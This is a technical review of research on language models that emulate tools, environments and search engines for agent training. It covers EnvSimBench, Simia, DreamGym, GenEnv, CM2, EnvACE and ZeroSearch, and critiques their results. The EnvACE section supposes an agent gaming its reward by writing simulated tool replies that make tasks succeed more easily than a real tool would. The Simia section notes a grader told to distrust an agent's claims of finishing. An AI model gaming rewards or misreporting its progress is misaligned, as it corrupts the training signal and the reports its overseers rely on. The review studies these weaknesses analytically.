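$$R = 0.1\,\text{acc}_{\text{all}} + 1.0\,\text{acc}_{\text{changed}} + 0.2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{all}}$ is accuracy over all properties, $\text{acc}_{\text{changed}}$ is accuracy over those that should change, and the last term is the binary reward.

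| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After fine-tuning on worked answers | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, binary reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, partial credit | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, listing only the changes | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

Overall, the small model nearly caught up with GPT-4, but most of its gain from reinforcement learning with partial credit came from transitions that left the state unchanged. The averages imply that these made up about 59% of the test transitions and accounted for about 87% of the gain. On transitions that changed the state, the small model remained 18 points behind GPT-4, and 26 points behind the 59.9% that GPT-4 reached when it wrote out the whole state.

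More than 85% of the training transitions left the state unchanged, so Wu and colleagues discarded most of these before reinforcement learning. Keeping more of them improved accuracy on unchanged states but reduced it on changed ones. A developer can therefore raise an emulator's overall score by training it on more calls that change nothing, but this makes the emulator less useful for teaching an agent what its actions do.

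### Checking the reply and the state separately

The games are simple, and GPT-4 is now an old model. EnvSimBench applies the same idea to business-like tools and to models from 2026. Liu and colleagues took 191 tool environments written in Python, for subjects such as fund management and equipment loans, and had GPT-4o mini make at most 30 calls in each. A program executed every call and recorded the reply and the state before and after. The researchers selected 400 samples from these records, covering 167 environments.

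Each emulated answer consists of a reply $\hat{o}_i$ and a list of changes $\hat{\Delta}_i$ to the current state $s_i$, and it receives two scores:

$$\text{FM}_i = \mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_i = o_i], \qquad \text{CM}_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{Apply}(s_i, \hat{\Delta}_i) = s'_i]$$

Feedback Match (FM) is 1 if the reply exactly matches the text the real code returned, and 0 otherwise. Config Match (CM) is 1 if every field of the resulting state is correct. These are strict versions of observation fidelity and state fidelity. Neither needs a language model as a judge, so they avoid the main weakness of the scores for simulated web APIs.

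The emulator's prompt contains the current state and the tool's code, so a developer could run the code instead. Supplying both only rules out poor memory as the cause of an error. An emulator given only a description and a history would presumably do worse.

Of the 400 calls, 100 left the state unchanged (20 failed and 80 succeeded). The other 300 each made between one and twelve changes.

| Model | Unchanged: reply exact (FM) | Unchanged: state exact (CM) | Changed: reply exact (FM) | Changed: state exact (CM) |
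|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 100% | 68.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 83% | 100% | 64.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 100% | 75.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78% | 100% | 72.7% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 99% | 12.0% | 17.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68% | 99% | 21.3% | 22.7% |
| GLM-5 | 77% | 100% | 81.7% | 21.3% |

The near-perfect scores on calls that leave the state unchanged are weak evidence of skill, because an emulator that always returned an empty list of changes would score 100% on those calls, 0% on the others and 25% overall. DeepSeek-V3.2's overall Config Match is 32.5%, only 7.5 points higher than that baseline, and the best model's is 42.3%.

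The overall figures also depend on the mix of calls. If nine in ten calls only looked something up, GPT-5.4's results imply that it would give the correct state after about 92% of calls. It would still get more than three-quarters of the state-changing calls wrong, and later look-ups depend on those calls.

### How accuracy falls as more fields change

Liu and colleagues later tested the seven models on a larger set, with 100 samples for each number of changes. The table gives the lowest and highest Config Match among the seven models for each set.

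| Changes made by the call | Samples in the original set | Config Match, original set | Config Match, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 16 | 6–50% | 6–24% |
| 12 | 4 | 0–25% | 0–10% |

The researchers call this fall a "state-change cliff". They say it begins at three changes in one place and at five in another, and the data do not show which is right. In the original set, most models did slightly better with three changes than with two. Across both sets, accuracy drops steeply with the first two changes and is close to zero by five.

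It then recovers at seven changes, because the number of changes is a poor measure of difficulty. For example, one call blocks a range of dates in a property's calendar by adding an identical entry for each day. Once a model has worked out the pattern, ten entries are hardly more difficult than two. A call that makes five unrelated changes to three records is much harder, since the model has to derive each value separately.

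Some of the original groups are too small for fine comparisons. The group with twelve changes has only four samples, so one more correct answer raises the score by 25 percentage points. The larger set gives more precise estimates. For Gemini at five changes, Config Match is 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 10.2%. This interval reflects only the choice of samples, not variation between repeated runs of the model.

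### Correct replies over wrong states

GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply to 81.7% of the state-changing calls but produced the right state for 21.3%. So most of its state errors must have come with a correct reply, which gave the agent no sign of the error, as with the library loan.

Liu and colleagues report that when DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini got the state wrong on samples with three or more changes, their replies were still correct 50 to 64% of the time. The detailed results imply higher figures: at least 61% for Gemini, 64% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 69% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for GLM-5. The published range probably uses the wrong denominator, because it fits a share of all 250 samples with three or more changes, including those where the state was right.

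On the larger set's 100 samples with three changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the correct reply every time but never produced the correct state. It produced the correct state for 24% of the original samples with three changes, which suggests that the two sets contain rather different calls.

A call to verify a one-time password shows how such errors arise. The real code makes five changes to the state, including marking the password as used and recording the time. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right reply, but none produced the right state. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini and GLM-5 all predicted the same three changes and missed the other two. Qwen found all five fields but gave a time that was 34 seconds off. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes at all.

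Models were especially likely to miss records that a call creates as a side effect, such as a log entry. Among failures with three or more changes where the real code added something new, models left out the additions 68 to 79% of the time.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 got the state wrong, their replies seldom matched the real tool's exactly, mostly because of formatting. The real tools wrap each message in a small structure that also records whether the call succeeded, and these two models often returned the bare message. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer as emulators, because a monitor that looks for mismatched replies would catch more of their errors. This seems doubtful, because a monitor needs the real reply for comparison, which developers using an emulator normally don't have, and a missing wrapper is no evidence about the state. On the larger set,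 Claude's replies to state-changing calls matched 50 to 80% of the time, so it did not omit the wrapper consistently.

### Invented obstacles

Other errors appear in the reply, but an agent would have little reason to doubt them. One call submits three wildlife observations made more than eleven days apart, and the real code accepts them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected all three as duplicates made within a minute of each other. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is an ordinary latitude. Claude and MiniMax accepted the observations but stored wrong values.

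In another sample, the state lists a task as "in progress" and the agent marks it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already completed, which contradicts the state in its prompt. Gemini made up an unmet dependency, and MiniMax reported that the task did not exist. Real task managers often have checks like these, and the models seem to have followed that convention instead of the code they were given.

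DeepSeek-V3.2 also once responded to a call to analyse Toyota's shares by reporting that it had analysed two stocks and storing a complete, internally consistent analysis of Sony, which the call had not requested. The emulator for StableToolBench tended towards the opposite of these false refusals, accepting calls that should have failed, because its prompt discouraged error messages. An agent that practises with either kind of emulator gets a wrong idea of which calls succeed.

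### Clocks, reasoning and exact matching

Part of the low score is unavoidable. When the task in the last section's example is completed, the real code stores the time to a hundredth of a second. The prompt does not contain that time, so an emulator could earn a Config Match only by luck. Values generated while the code runs, like this one, occur in 23 to 28% of the failures with three or more changes.

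They explain only part of the problem. If every failure that involved such a value were counted as a success, even when the model had made other mistakes, Config Match at three or more changes would rise to between 30 and 42% for the six models with published figures, so most of the resulting states would still be wrong.

Liu and colleagues give no such breakdown for calls with one or two changes, where the clock may matter more. A call that changes a status and records when it changed makes two changes, and the recorded time is unpredictable. On the larger set, six very different models scored between 35 and 39% at two changes, which would make sense if many of those samples were impossible for all of them.

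The main runs had reasoning switched off, so the models answered without first working through the code. Switching it on made little difference to Config Match on state-changing calls, which rose from 10.0% to 19.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 but moved by less than three points for every other model. The best result was 24.7%, from Qwen. Gemini's replies improved much more than its predicted states. Its Feedback Match rose from 72.7% to 86.3%, but its Config Match rose only from 22.7% to 24.0%.

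Specialised training also improved replies more than state predictions. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from other environments, and it reached 45.3% Config Match overall, better than any of the seven large models without reasoning. But in cases with five state changes, it wrote the exact reply 94% of the time and produced the right state only 2% of the time, and almost all of its errors were invisible to the agent.

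Exact matching may still be too strict. It counts a time that is 34 seconds off the same as a one-time password that still works after its first use, although the first error rarely matters and the second matters a great deal. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes accepting an emulated state if the agent makes the same decisions as it would in the real environment. Harmless differences in wording and timing would then not count as errors. But if the test is applied one step at a time, it would also miss the wrong states described above, because an agent that receives the right reply has no reason to act differently. The comparison has to continue until the agent makes a call that reads one of the wrong fields.

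## Training agents on simulated tools: Simia

An emulator that makes silent state errors, like those in EnvSimBench, could still be useful for training if what the agent learns also works with real tools. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) tested this with Simia, a project by researchers at Microsoft, the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University.

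Simia has two forms, one for each of the usual ways to train an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, training on finished examples makes a model more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from the reward for each attempt. Fine-tuning examples already contain the tools' replies, but reinforcement learning needs a new reply for every call the agent makes, so something has to emulate the tools throughout training.

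### Whole trajectories from a few examples

For fine-tuning, an OpenAI reasoning model (GPT-5 or o4-mini) writes a complete trajectory in one go, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' replies. The model is given the tool descriptions, the rules the agent must follow, the required format and one existing trajectory, and is told to create a new task that calls for similar problem-solving.

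The existing trajectories, called seeds, came from other datasets. Li and colleagues had a language model discard seeds that were incomplete, illogical or badly formatted. After generation, a program repaired broken formatting and removed trajectories that used non-existent tools. These final checks cover only structure, so they would not catch a reply that contradicts an earlier one, or a booking that never appears in the customer's record.

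The researchers expanded about 5,000 customer-service seeds into 90,000 trajectories, and 668 seeds for operating systems, online shopping and web browsing into 15,000. For office work, they expanded 76 seeds into 30,000 trajectories. Each office seed used a single application, such as a calendar, while the new tasks combined several.

### A customer with an invented record

Li and colleagues give the example of a call to an airline's `get_user_details` function for the user ID `nina_cho_7712`. The reference trajectory contains no such call, so the emulator has no record to copy. In its reasoning, the emulator notes this, looks for information about the customer in the airline's policy and the details of a reservation, and concludes that the remaining fields "can be filled with plausible data". It returns a complete profile with an email address, a New York street address, a date of birth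 in March 1990, a credit card, a regular membership and one reservation.

Much of this invention is harmless, because the agent will probably never need the date of birth. The membership level could matter more, since if the airline gives some members better terms, the invented level determines what the agent may offer. But the agent can still learn to look up a customer before changing a booking, and that habit is useful even if the profile is false, provided that later replies stay consistent with it.

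The emulator can draw on some data from real environments, although the paper describes the simulation as "without access to actual testbed data or APIs". The seeds contain replies from working environments, and the emulator's customer-service prompt instructs it to reuse any relevant results from the reference conversation. The prompt for office tasks has a slot labelled "Testbed Data of the task". If that slot holds the task's starting files, the emulator doesn't have to generate them, but it still has to predict what each action does to them.

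### Scores after fine-tuning

The researchers tested their agents on three benchmarks. In τ²-Bench, an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop while following company rules. OfficeBench sets tasks that involve several office applications. AgentBench covers many kinds of agent work, and the researchers used its operating system, online shopping and web browsing tasks. The "real" environments in these comparisons are mostly hand-written programs with their own data, not live airlines or offices, but unlike the emulator, they compute their replies.

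The table gives average scores in per cent for two small open models.

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Trained on seeds | Trained on simulated trajectories | GPT-4o, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| τ²-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| OfficeBench | Qwen3-8B | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.0 | 62.7 |
| OfficeBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 | 62.7 |
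| AgentBench | Qwen3-8B | 32.8 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| AgentBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 36.4 | 41.6 | 38.1 |

Qwen3-8B's score of 2.0 on OfficeBench is misleadingly low, because the untrained model got stuck in long, repetitive reasoning. A model with 32 billion parameters rose from 36.9 to 58.9 on τ²-Bench, above GPT-4o but below GPT-4.1 (59.1) and o4-mini (63.2).

These are large gains, but the simulated datasets were also far larger than the seed sets. Li and colleagues therefore compared Qwen2.5-7B trained on real trajectories with the same model trained on an equal number of simulated ones. The results were similar on OfficeBench and AgentBench. On τ²-Bench, with 5,000 trajectories in each set, the model trained on simulated trajectories did better.

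GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the agent's side of the simulated trajectories as well as the tools' replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the replies. Better decisions by the agent could make up for worse replies from the tools. The choice of model matters, since training on 15,000 trajectories from GPT-5 led to scores of 30 on the airline tasks and 40.2 on the shop tasks, compared with 20 and 28.7 for the same number from o4-mini. On OfficeBench, an equal-sized comparison can also use only 76 examples, which may be too few to reveal a difference.

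On the shopping part of AgentBench, the extra simulated data hardly helped. Qwen3-8B scored 68.6 after training on the seeds and 67.3 after training on the simulated set, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.2 and 69.2. The models may already have learned most of what they could about the site from the seeds. Unpredictable search results, already a problem for the WebShop emulator, may be another reason.

### o4-mini as the office and the examiner

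In Simia's second form, o4-mini answers the agent's tool calls one at a time, basing each reply on the tool descriptions, the reply format, the history and a reference trajectory. When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, o4-mini reads the whole trajectory and awards 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its instructions for the office tasks warn it not to accept the agent's claim to have finished.

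Li and colleagues trained the agent with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. With 16 attempts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, attempt $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every attempt equals the average, so the agent learns nothing from that task.

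The researchers took the Qwen2.5-7B model they had fine-tuned on simulated trajectories and trained it further on OfficeBench tasks that use one application. They then tested it on tasks that use two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Fine-tuning on simulated trajectories | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
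| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The agent trained with the emulator therefore did better in OfficeBench than the agent trained in OfficeBench itself. On τ²-Bench, reinforcement learning with the emulator produced much smaller gains, raising this model's average from 40.1 to 42.8 and Qwen3-8B's from 49.3 to 51.0.

### The lunch break

Li and colleagues attribute the OfficeBench result to differences in error messages. When a call fails, the real environment returns a short, fixed message. In their example, the emulator instead reported that the requested time overlapped with a lunch break. The agent changed its plan and eventually earned the reward.

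This explanation is plausible because GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same task. If a terse message leaves all 16 attempts stuck, the agent learns nothing from the task. If a fuller message lets even two of them succeed, training can reinforce what those two did. An agent can therefore learn more from an unfaithful environment than from a faithful one. The final test was still in the real environment, which gave its usual short messages.

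o4-mini may have found the lunch break in the task's calendar or made it up, as emulators in EnvSimBench made up unmet dependencies. An invented conflict still gives the agent practice in reading an error and choosing another time, but an agent that meets many such conflicts may learn to avoid times that a real calendar would accept.

But the evidence that training in the simulated office worked better is thin. The published scores are consistent with test sets of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks. If those are the sizes, the two-application scores of 64.7% and 60.8% correspond to 33 and 31 solved tasks, and the gap on the three-application set is about three tasks. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. The researchers report that the simulated environment stayed ahead on the three-application tasks throughout training, but this is weak additional evidence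 because successive checkpoints of the same model are not independent tests.

The comparison also covers only one small model and one benchmark. The researchers did not repeat it on τ²-Bench, because that benchmark's real environment needs a simulated customer as well.

The reward is another possible cause. In the simulated run, o4-mini decided whether the agent had succeeded. If the real run used OfficeBench's own checks, the two runs differed in their rewards as well as their error messages. If o4-mini was lenient, it may have rewarded a nearly correct spreadsheet that a strict program would reject, giving the agent more to learn from early in training. This could not have inflated the final scores directly, because they come from the benchmark.

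A cleaner experiment would keep the real tools and checks and change only the messages. *SEAL* (2026) describes a suitable method, which adds hints to failed calls, such as the name of a missing argument, without changing the tools or the program that checks the result. More feedback doesn't necessarily help every agent, though. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small agents that repeat a call that has just failed. Most agent software copies the failed call word for word into the context, next to the error message, so the context gives the model an example of the call it should avoid.

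### How realistic does practice have to be?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, published the same month as Simia, that training requires interactions that are varied, informative and faithful to cause and effect, but not perfectly realistic environments. In their system, DreamGym, an "experience model" reasons about each action before writing the next state and the reward. It also looks up similar past interactions and writes new variations of tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

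The researchers trained three small models with two reinforcement learning methods, which gives six comparisons per benchmark between DreamGym and the real environment. On the shopping site WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO scored 63.9% when trained in DreamGym and 65.0% after 80,000 steps in the real environment. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, the scores were 66.3% and 70.9%. Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of training "on par", which is fair for WebShop but overstates the ALFWorld results, where training in DreamGym gave the lower score in all six comparisons. Errors in the emulated state may do more damage in household tasks because these depend on where the agent has left things.

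DreamGym did best in all six comparisons on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, but its success rates were only 9.1% to 14.5%. The paper's text gives success rates above 30%, which its own results contradict, though a relative improvement of over 30% would fit them. The real environment was also poorly suited to training, since the researchers could run only four sessions at a time and the benchmark misjudged some attempts. An emulator may have done better simply because it was available and reset properly.

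Chen and colleagues list DreamGym as using no real data, but this only counts the agent's own training. They had fine-tuned the experience model on real trajectories, including 3,600 from WebShop. At about ten steps each, those would contain some 36,000 steps, nearly half of what the conventionally trained agent used. The saving is still worthwhile, because the trajectories can come from existing public datasets and one experience model can serve many training runs. After a further 5,000 steps of real practice, the same Llama agent reached 75.0% on WebShop and 75.9% on ALFWorld, above the agent trained only in the real environments.

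The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that an agent with behaviour $\pi$ can expect in the real environment, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If training in the emulator changes $\pi$ to $\pi'$, then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge G - D - 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right).$$

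Here $G$ is the gain estimated in the emulator, $D$ is a penalty for changing the agent too much at once, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step. $\varepsilon_R$ is the emulator's worst error in the reward, and $\varepsilon_P$ is its worst error in the next-state probabilities. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that accurate rewards and consistent transitions matter, but strict fidelity does not.

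The formula is much stricter than that. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum reward is 1 and the worst transition error is only 0.01, the last term alone is 3.6, although an agent that earns a single reward at the end of a task can never gain more than 1. Because $\varepsilon_P$ is the worst-case error, one call that the emulator always gets wrong can raise it to 1, however good the other replies are. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to emulators like those in EnvSimBench. Training with them may still be useful, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

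### Choosing tasks and splitting the verdict

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, use a simulator to write the tasks instead of the tools' replies. They reward it most when the agent succeeds about half the time:

$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\left(-\beta(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2\right)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the agent's success rate on a batch of tasks, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls as that rate moves away from one half. The researchers show that, under simple assumptions, the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. The signal is strongest when $p$ is one half and zero when every attempt has the same result, as in the GRPO example.

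A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 14.2% to 54.5% on ALFWorld, scored one step at a time, and its average across five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 53.6%. A version whose simulator wrote new tasks without this reward did worse, so the choice of difficulty evidently contributed. Difficulty may also have mattered in Simia, where fuller error messages could have helped partly by making impossible tasks solvable, regardless of what the agent learned from the messages.

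Zhang and colleagues' CM2 grades each turn with yes-or-no questions instead of giving the whole attempt one verdict. GPT-5 writes the questions by breaking down the desired behaviour in each turn, and ties each question to evidence in an existing trajectory. One question is whether the assistant suggested cheaper vans after finding that the payments exceeded the customer's budget. During training, a smaller model answers the questions and also simulates tool replies when no recorded reply is available. Narrow questions leave less room for an arbitrary verdict, but the smaller model may still miss an error that it introduced itself when simulating a tool.

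Reinforcement learning with these checklists produced higher scores than fine-tuning on the same examples, by about 8 points on τ²-Bench, 10 on the multi-turn part of BFCL-V4 (a test of function calling) and 13 on ToolSandbox (another tool-use benchmark). The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning because the fine-tuned agent was weak. The final agent scored 26.8% on τ²-Bench, while an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 32.0%.

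### Gains that stay close to the training tasks

Simia's training data covered airline and retail, the same two fields for which Li and colleagues reported τ²-Bench results. *EnvACE* reports a wider test of an 8-billion-parameter Simia model, alongside Qwen3-8B, the model such agents start from.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Simia model |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | 28.0 | 51.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 41.2 | 49.3 |
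| τ²-Bench, telecom | 20.8 | 15.1 |
| BFCL V4 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| VitaBench (food delivery, travel and other services) | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| FinMCP-Bench (financial tools) | 41.2 | 16.0 |

The model improved on the two kinds of task it practised and became worse at everything else. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and part of the fall may be due to format. On BFCL's fixed set of function calls, the Simia model scored 32.5, compared with 88.1 for Qwen3-8B, but it did better on questions where the right response is to make no call. A model that often failed to produce a recognisable call would show this pattern.

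Emulated replies probably didn't cause Simia's losses. Zhang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on about 5,000 examples that covered airline and retail tasks but not telecom. It scored 37.0% on telecom, compared with 23.7% for a version that was only fine-tuned on the same data. Narrow fine-tuning on 90,000 similar trajectories seems a more likely cause of Simia's losses, and a similar number of real trajectories might well have caused them too.

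### An agent that rehearses the reply

*EnvACE* removes the separate emulator. During training, the agent writes a tool call, switches roles to write the reply it expects, and then continues as if the tool had sent it. Both roles use the same model, and both receive a reward that depends on whether the task succeeded.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 32.9 across BFCL V4, τ²-Bench and VitaBench, compared with 28.5 for Qwen3-8B. On τ²-Bench it scored 36.7, while training with ordinary GRPO gave 31.2. A version with separate models for acting and rehearsing scored 35.5, so sharing one model accounts for only 1.2 points of the 5.5-point gain over GRPO.

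A weakness of this reward is that the agent, when it simulates the tool, gets more reward for replies that lead to success than for replies a real tool would give. For example, a simulated booking system that always has a free seat would make tasks easier, and only the grader at the end could detect the problem.

The results at test time suggest that the agent learned something true about the tools. Before acting in the real environment, it rehearsed each task twice and wrote itself a summary, and its τ²-Bench score rose from 31.4 to 38.0 in a single run. When the untrained model rehearsed instead, the score rose only to 32.2, so the extra computation cannot explain much of the gain.

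The alternative is to generate working code for the environments, as the *VULCAN* framework does. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 coded environments, each with a database that a program can compare before and after the agent acts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) notes that code is impractical for some services, such as search engines. In the *EnvACE* tests, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained in the coded environments averaged 28.6, below the 32.9 of the agent that rehearsed its own replies. The two agents had different training tasks, so the scores don't isolate the effect of using code instead of emulation.

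An agent trained by rehearsal has had a lot of practice writing its own tool results, so the software around it must keep these separate from real ones. *EnvACE* stresses that a rehearsed reply is a prediction, not a verified fact, and recommends keeping real execution and checks wherever mistakes would have serious consequences, as in finance.

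## A simulated search engine: ZeroSearch

*ZeroSearch* (2025) trained search agents on documents that a language model had made up. When the agents were then given real Google results, they did about as well as agents trained on real search, even though a search agent depends on the results for facts it does not have. With a booking tool, by contrast, a plausible reply may be all an agent needs for practice.

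The agents answer factual questions, and they can search several times before giving an answer.

### Useful and noisy documents

To build the simulator, the researchers first had a language model answer questions using a real search engine. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the documents it had retrieved as useful, and otherwise as noisy. These labels are crude, because a model can retrieve good documents and still answer wrongly. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write either kind of document for a given query.

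During the agent's training, the simulator's prompt contains the agent's query and an instruction to write either useful or noisy documents. It also contains the original question and its correct answer, so the simulator can write a useful document even on a subject missing from its own training data.

The share of noisy documents rises as training goes on. At step $i$ of $m$, the simulator writes noisy documents with probability

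$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m} - 1}{b - 1}\,(p_e - p_s),$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the first and last probabilities and $b$ is 4 by default. For the 7-billion-parameter agents, the probability rises from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through it is only 0.25, so most of the increase comes late, when the agent already knows how to search.

The reward depends only on the final answer. It is an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the agent's answer and those of the correct one:

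$$r = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the agent's answer} + \text{words in the correct answer}}$$

If the correct answer is "Tom Dumoulin", an agent that writes exactly that scores 1. An agent that writes "Tom Dumoulin of Team Sunweb" scores 4/7, or about 0.57, because the extra words lower the score.

ZeroSearch also excludes the simulated documents from the training loss, so the agent learns to write thoughts, queries and answers but not the documents. Without this step, one agent's average score fell from 36.1 to 34.5.

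### Scores with real search

All the agents used Google in testing, whatever they had trained with. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks for an agent with 3 billion parameters.

| Simulator used in training | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| 14 billion parameters | 31.5 | 34.5 |

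The same agent scored 8.8 before training and 32.8 after training with Google. Training with even the weakest simulator therefore produced 86% of the gain from training with real search. Much of that gain probably came from learning the format and when to search, neither of which requires true documents.

Larger simulators did better, and the largest beat Google by 1.7 points. Across six agents, training with the 14-billion-parameter simulator beat training with real search by 0.5 to 3.6 points. These differences are small, given that changing the reinforcement learning algorithm alone lowered the 3-billion-parameter agent's score from 34.5 to 32.7.

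*ZeroSearch* attributes much of the advantage to the rising noise. When the researchers fixed the probability of noise at 0.5, the same agent scored 32.6, slightly below the result with Google. But the rising schedule for this agent ended at 0.25, so the fixed version had at least twice as much noise throughout. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the rising schedule did better because the noise increased over time or because there was less of it.

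Later results are much less consistent. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ZeroSearch with Search-R1, a method that trains agents on real documents, using Llama models with 8 billion parameters. ZeroSearch scored higher with the instruction-tuned model (41.5 to 37.1) but lower with the base model (27.9 to 40.4). *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.9 for a ZeroSearch agent with 7 billion parameters, and either 39.7 or 52.6 for Search-R1, depending on the algorithm. Simulated search can clearly teach an agent to use a real engine, but whether it teaches as well as real documents depends a great deal on how carefully researchers trained the agent used for comparison.

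### What it costs

*ZeroSearch* estimates that one training run of about 12 hours makes 64,000 searches. These would cost $586.70 through a commercial service that sells Google results. Renting processors to run the simulator instead would cost $17.70, $35.40 or $70.80, depending on the simulator's size.

The saving depends on the price of a search. The Google estimate is about 0.9 cents per search. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 720,000 searches at just over $500, or about 0.07 cents each. At that price, 64,000 searches would cost about $45, less than running the largest simulator. The simulator's figures also leave out the real searches and computing needed to fine-tune it. However, the estimate allows for only one search per attempt, and agents often make several.

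### True answers in false documents

*ZeroSearch* gives samples of the simulated documents but no measure of their accuracy. For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, a document labelled useful correctly names Tom Dumoulin but puts Geraint Thomas, who won, in third place. For a question about the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*, the useful documents correctly name *The Angel of Darkness*, which came out in 1997, but one dates it to 2018 and another to 1994. A document labelled noisy for the same query correctly dates *The Alienist* to 1994. The labels therefore indicate whether a document contains the answer but give little information about the accuracy of the rest.

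*Qwen-AgentWorld* comes closer to a measurement by comparing simulated replies with real ones in seven kinds of environment, including search, command lines and phone apps. A language model that was shown the real reply scored each simulated one for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Every simulator scored lowest on search. The best search score was 37.8 out of 100, from the project's own 397-billion-parameter model trained for simulation, while the best scores for software engineering and general tool calls were 68.5 and 70.1. Factuality scored lowest of the five criteria overall.

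The judge compares each reply with one set of real results, so a simulator that returned different but accurate pages would lose marks. A score of 37.8 therefore does not mean that 62% of the statements were false. The score also depends on more than knowledge. When the developers trained a simulator by reinforcement learning on command-line data alone, its search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0. A model learns very little about the world from shell output, so most of this improvement must have come from better form or closer attention to context.

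### A prize awarded too late

Search results supply facts, but a language model simulating a search engine can return only what it learned in training, what its prompt contains, or what it makes up.

Suppose the agent is asked where the winner of the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature was born. The winner was László Krasznahorkai, born in Gyula, Hungary. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so a simulator built on it has no information about the award. The agent sensibly starts by searching for the winner's name.

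A real search engine returns Krasznahorkai, and a second search returns Gyula. A simulator without the answer has to guess a winner, perhaps Haruki Murakami. The agent then searches for Murakami's birthplace, and the simulator correctly returns Kyoto. The agent answers "Kyoto" and gets a reward of 0, although both searches were good.

ZeroSearch's simulator would have "Gyula" in its prompt. It might work backwards from the town to Krasznahorkai, whose birthplace was public knowledge long before the prize, or it might name Murakami and write that he was born in Gyula. In the second case, the agent would receive the full reward for reasoning based on two false facts. Keeping documents out of the training loss only partly protects against this, because the agent repeats what it reads in its own reasoning, and training reinforces that.

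Putting the answer in the prompt also requires knowing it in advance. Training questions come with answers, but a deployed agent has to look up things nobody has answered for it, and for those it needs a real search engine.

The published scores hardly test this limit. Fan and colleagues date six of the seven benchmarks to 2017–2022, well before the simulators were trained. A benchmark of questions about last month's news would test it properly, provided the simulator had no access to the answers.

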